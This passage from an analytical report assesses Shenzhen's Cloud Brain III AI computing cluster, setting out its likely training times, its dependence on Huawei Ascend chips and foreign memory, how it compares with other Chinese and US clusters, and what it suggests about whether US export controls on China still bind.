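The central government has meanwhile taken up the broader idea of a national computing network. In 2022 it began building eight regional computing hubs, partly to move computing work from the crowded east to western regions with more clean energy. One of the hubs is in the Greater Bay Area around Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Macau. In December 2023 five government bodies called for a nationally integrated computing network. By April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had named computing as one of six national networks, alongside water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics.

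今日热点网 presents the laboratory's project as groundwork for this national programme. That is plausible, but the outlet has an interest in stressing the laboratory's importance, and its article doesn't report that the government has given Cloud Brain III a formal role in the national network.

The machine would also be a small part of the country's total capacity. According to the article, China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power in FP16 at the end of June 2026. If Cloud Brain III's rating is also in FP16, the finished machine would add about 0.7% to that total, and the part in trial operation about 0.5%. It would be useful to the network mainly because it would put so much capacity in one place, for jobs too large to divide among smaller centres.

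## What the machine shows about China's own supply of AI computing

Commentators often treat large Chinese clusters as proof that US export controls have failed. Applied to Cloud Brain III, the argument runs as follows:

1. The machine runs at its stated scale.
2. Its parts are Chinese.
3. China can build more such machines at will.
4. Export controls therefore no longer limit Chinese AI.

Each of the three premises is partly true, but none is true in the strong form that the conclusion needs.

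### Scale and training times

The 10,000 petaflops in trial operation are a peak rating. The machine's training speed depends on its utilisation, the share of that rating that a real training run achieves.

Two 2025 papers from Huawei on its own language models give an idea of what Ascend chips can do. *Pangu Ultra* reports a utilisation of just over 50% on 8,192 chips for a model with 135 billion parameters. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports 30% on about 6,000 chips for a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilisation because their chips exchange more data. Cloud Brain III is meant for models with a trillion parameters, which often have this design, so 30% seems the safer assumption. Even that may be too high, because utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow, and the full machine would probably have more than twice as many chips as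 either run used.

At 30%, the finished machine would do 4.8 quintillion useful operations per second. Dividing the size of a training run by that speed gives the time it would take:

| Operations in the training run | 10,000 petaflops at 30% | 16,000 petaflops at 30% | 16,000 petaflops at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 39 days | 24 days | 14 days |
| 5×10^26 | 5.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |

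A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. Pangu Ultra was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10^25 operations. Cloud Brain III could therefore train a model of that size in about a month.

The larger run is roughly the size that outside researchers estimated for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more computing. A developer wouldn't spend three years on one run, since the model would be out of date before it was finished. The machine is large enough for serious research and many useful models, but too small to repeat even a 2025 frontier run in a reasonable time.

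These times also hold only if the machine keeps working. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) gives a daily failure rate of 0.3 per thousand for equipment in the first phase of another Shenzhen cluster. If that rate applied to each of the roughly 20,500 chips in the completed Cloud Brain III, about six would fail every day. A failure can stop the whole job until the operators reload its last saved state.

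Outside developers have had more trouble with Ascend chips than Huawei's papers suggest. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### Whose chips, and whose memory

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and writes the software that runs on them. Global Times describes the other Shenzhen cluster, which uses the Ascend 910C, as built with "100 percent advanced domestic chips", but this is accurate only in the sense that the chips' design is Chinese.

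Companies outside mainland China made parts of at least some of Huawei's 910C chips. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples and found that TSMC had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The memory came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. Cloud Brain III would need about 41,000 dies, or 1.4% of that stock. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, also produces Ascend dies. Nothing links the samples that TechInsights examined to Cloud Brain III, so the cluster's chips could have come from either manufacturer.

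Huawei's newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank the dies from 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and the share of working dies falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70% of small phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, work. At the same defect density, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. These percentages are illustrative, not SMIC's actual yields.

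SMIC also makes chips slowly. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend processor takes around eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC. Dies made in China still depend on foreign equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC can get lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that are good enough for chips of this class.

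The weakest part of the supply chain is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor. Without it, an AI chip often has to wait for data. Washington restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks, including seven million from Samsung in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that supply was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Cloud Brain III would need around 164,000 stacks, just over 1% of the total.

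Epoch AI has estimated where the memory for Huawei's 2026 production comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, possibly from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

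On these figures, about a third of the chips use foreign memory. But the 910C is faster than the 950 in 16-bit arithmetic, so chips with foreign memory supply about 43% of the computing power, compared with about 14% from chips with Chinese HBM.

Even that 14% may be too high, because Epoch AI bases its estimate on factory capacity and assumed yields, not a count of finished products. Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer makes HBM in volume yet and that Huawei hasn't named the source of the memory it sells under its own brand. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

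Huawei may not be able to end this dependence soon. According to anonymous sources cited by the news site The Information, it has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). It has also reportedly asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

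### Whether China can build more

The best evidence that the design can be repeated comes from a national prize. On 8 July 2026 the laboratory, Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University and other partners won a first prize in the State Scientific and Technological Progress Award for the "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" computing system and its industrial use. According to *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (深圳特区报, 2026), the project:

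- guided the construction of 25 AI computing centres, in Beijing, Wuhan and other cities
- led companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile to build more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 cards each
- helped bring total shipments of the chips to over a million
- supported the training or use of more than half of China's large models.

The newspaper names Cloud Brain II, so the prize is not evidence of how well Cloud Brain III works. The shipment figure is believable. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, about 1.3 million in all. Many of those chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the prize is weak evidence that Chinese factories can supply all the system's parts, though it is good evidence that Chinese engineers can copy the system many times.

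Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is 1.5 million chips, equal in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Cloud Brain III at full size would equal about 16,200 H100s, so that output would be enough for about 54 such machines.

Other buyers want the same chips, though. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei is also the largest Chinese chip supplier to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

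Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September. Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT rose 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of memory, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market for several times the price abroad. Part of the increase reflects a worldwide memory shortage, so the export controls can't explain all of it. Huawei admitted in September that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

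China can therefore build more clusters like Cloud Brain III, but not at will. Each one competes for a limited number of chips, which the state would have to take from other users.

### How it compares with other clusters

One Chinese system already appears to be much larger than Cloud Brain III. The claim that Cloud Brain III will be China's largest machine comes from misreading a report by 财联社, in which "facility" refers to a 大科学装置, or major state research facility. That category excludes commercial clusters.

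| System | Rated computing power | Cards | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain III, Shenzhen | 10 exaflops, with 16 planned | About 20,500 when complete, if all are 910Cs | October 2026 (trial) |
| Sugon's Dawning 8000, Zhengzhou | Roughly 50 exaflops, precision unknown | 100,000 | July 2026 |
| Other Shenzhen cluster | 11 exaflops, or 14 with its first phase | More than 10,000 | March 2026 |
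| Beijing AI Public Computing Platform | More than 10 exaflops | Unknown | March 2025 |

The figure for Sugon's machine is a rough inference. IT之家 (2026), in *“能装一个宇宙”*, says that the machine's peak output in one second equals what all of humanity could calculate in 200 years. If eight billion people each did one sum per second, that would be about 50 quintillion operations. The machine handles numbers from 64-bit to 8-bit, and the comparison doesn't specify a precision. Even so, with 100,000 cards, it clearly has more cards than Cloud Brain III and probably more computing power.

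It was also fully loaded in its first week and handled more than 150,000 jobs a day, according to People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026). Most of these jobs must have been small, so the report doesn't prove that all 100,000 cards can train one model together. 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), which reads like company publicity, says that over 70 applications have run on the scale of 10,000 cards. Sugon uses chips from the Chinese company Hygon, which shows that Huawei is not the only domestic option. Sugon has also begun work on a second system of the same size.

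The other Shenzhen cluster is a separate facility from Cloud Brain III, but it is easy to confuse with it because it is in the same city, uses the 910C and has a similar rating. It went into service in March 2026 as the second phase of a project, adding 11,000 petaflops to the 3,000 already running, for a total of 14,000. Cloud Brain III started trial operation seven months later and has a target of 16,000. At the 910C's rating of 0.78 petaflops, the second phase would need about 14,100 cards to reach 11,000 petaflops. That fits its description as a "10,000-card level" cluster, which Global Times explains means one with more than 10,000 cards.

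Beijing's platform reached 10,000 petaflops 19 months before Cloud Brain III did. Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) reports that the platform's construction began in September 2023, less than two months before Gao announced the Shenzhen machine. The newspaper doesn't name the chips, so the platform may not be evidence of China's own supply.

American clusters are much larger. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis already had 100,000 H100s in 2024, which gave it about six times the computing power planned for Cloud Brain III. In 2025 Oracle planned to install around 400,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At roughly 2.5 petaflops per chip in FP16, the full site would have about 1,000 exaflops, more than 60 times the target in Shenzhen. Fewer chips than planned may be running in Abilene in late 2026.

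The finished Cloud Brain III is a small part of China's total AI computing capacity. That total rose from about 790 exaflops in mid-2025 to 2,592 at the end of September 2026, when it was 146% higher than a year earlier, according to Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. Cloud Brain III would have been 2% of the mid-2025 total but is 0.6% of the latest one. Between July and September 2026 alone, China added about 400 exaflops, or 25 times the capacity of Cloud Brain III.

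Huawei's chips can't account for all this growth. The national total rose by about 1,000 exaflops in the first nine months of 2026, equal to around a million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 in the whole year. The rest presumably came from other Chinese chipmakers, imported chips or changes in what the government counts. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rent in data centres abroad or obtained through smugglers, so a strong Chinese model doesn't by itself show that China has a strong supply of its own chips.

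### Whether the export controls still bind

Those who think the controls have failed can point to growth that the controls were meant to prevent. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million. The gap is mainly due to the 950PR, which uses no HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of answering users that depends least on memory speed.

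The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share in China has "dropped to zero", and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two Chinese companies to dominate sales for AI servers. More customers bring more money and practical experience. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers who have to use Ascend find faults in its software and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. On this view, the controls gained the United States a few years but created a lasting competitor.

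Those who think the controls still work compare China's computing supply with what it could have had without them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its uncertainty range goes no higher than 6%. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028. Patel and colleagues estimate that, with enough memory, Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026. They assume SMIC would have devoted the necessary capacity to Ascend, and they argue for tighter controls, so their estimate is probably best read as an upper limit. More tellingly, they also report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM restrictions during trade talks, which it would have had little reason to do if the controls no longer affected it.

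The two sides partly disagree about what the controls were for. If the aim was to stop China from building large AI clusters such as Cloud Brain III, they have failed, as many such clusters now exist. The evidence from 2026 suggests that they still work if the aim was to keep China's total computing power well below that of the United States, though they cause growing losses in sales and give China a strong incentive to replace foreign parts.

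Cloud Brain III can't settle the dispute, because it is small enough for Huawei to have built it entirely from stockpiled foreign dies and memory. Huawei's output after 2026 will be a better test, because Epoch AI expects the foreign memory stockpile to run out by the end of that year. CXMT has begun small-scale production of a more advanced type of HBM and plans to expand it significantly in 2027, according to TrendForce. If Huawei's output keeps growing without the stockpile or large-scale smuggling, the case that the controls have failed will become much stronger.
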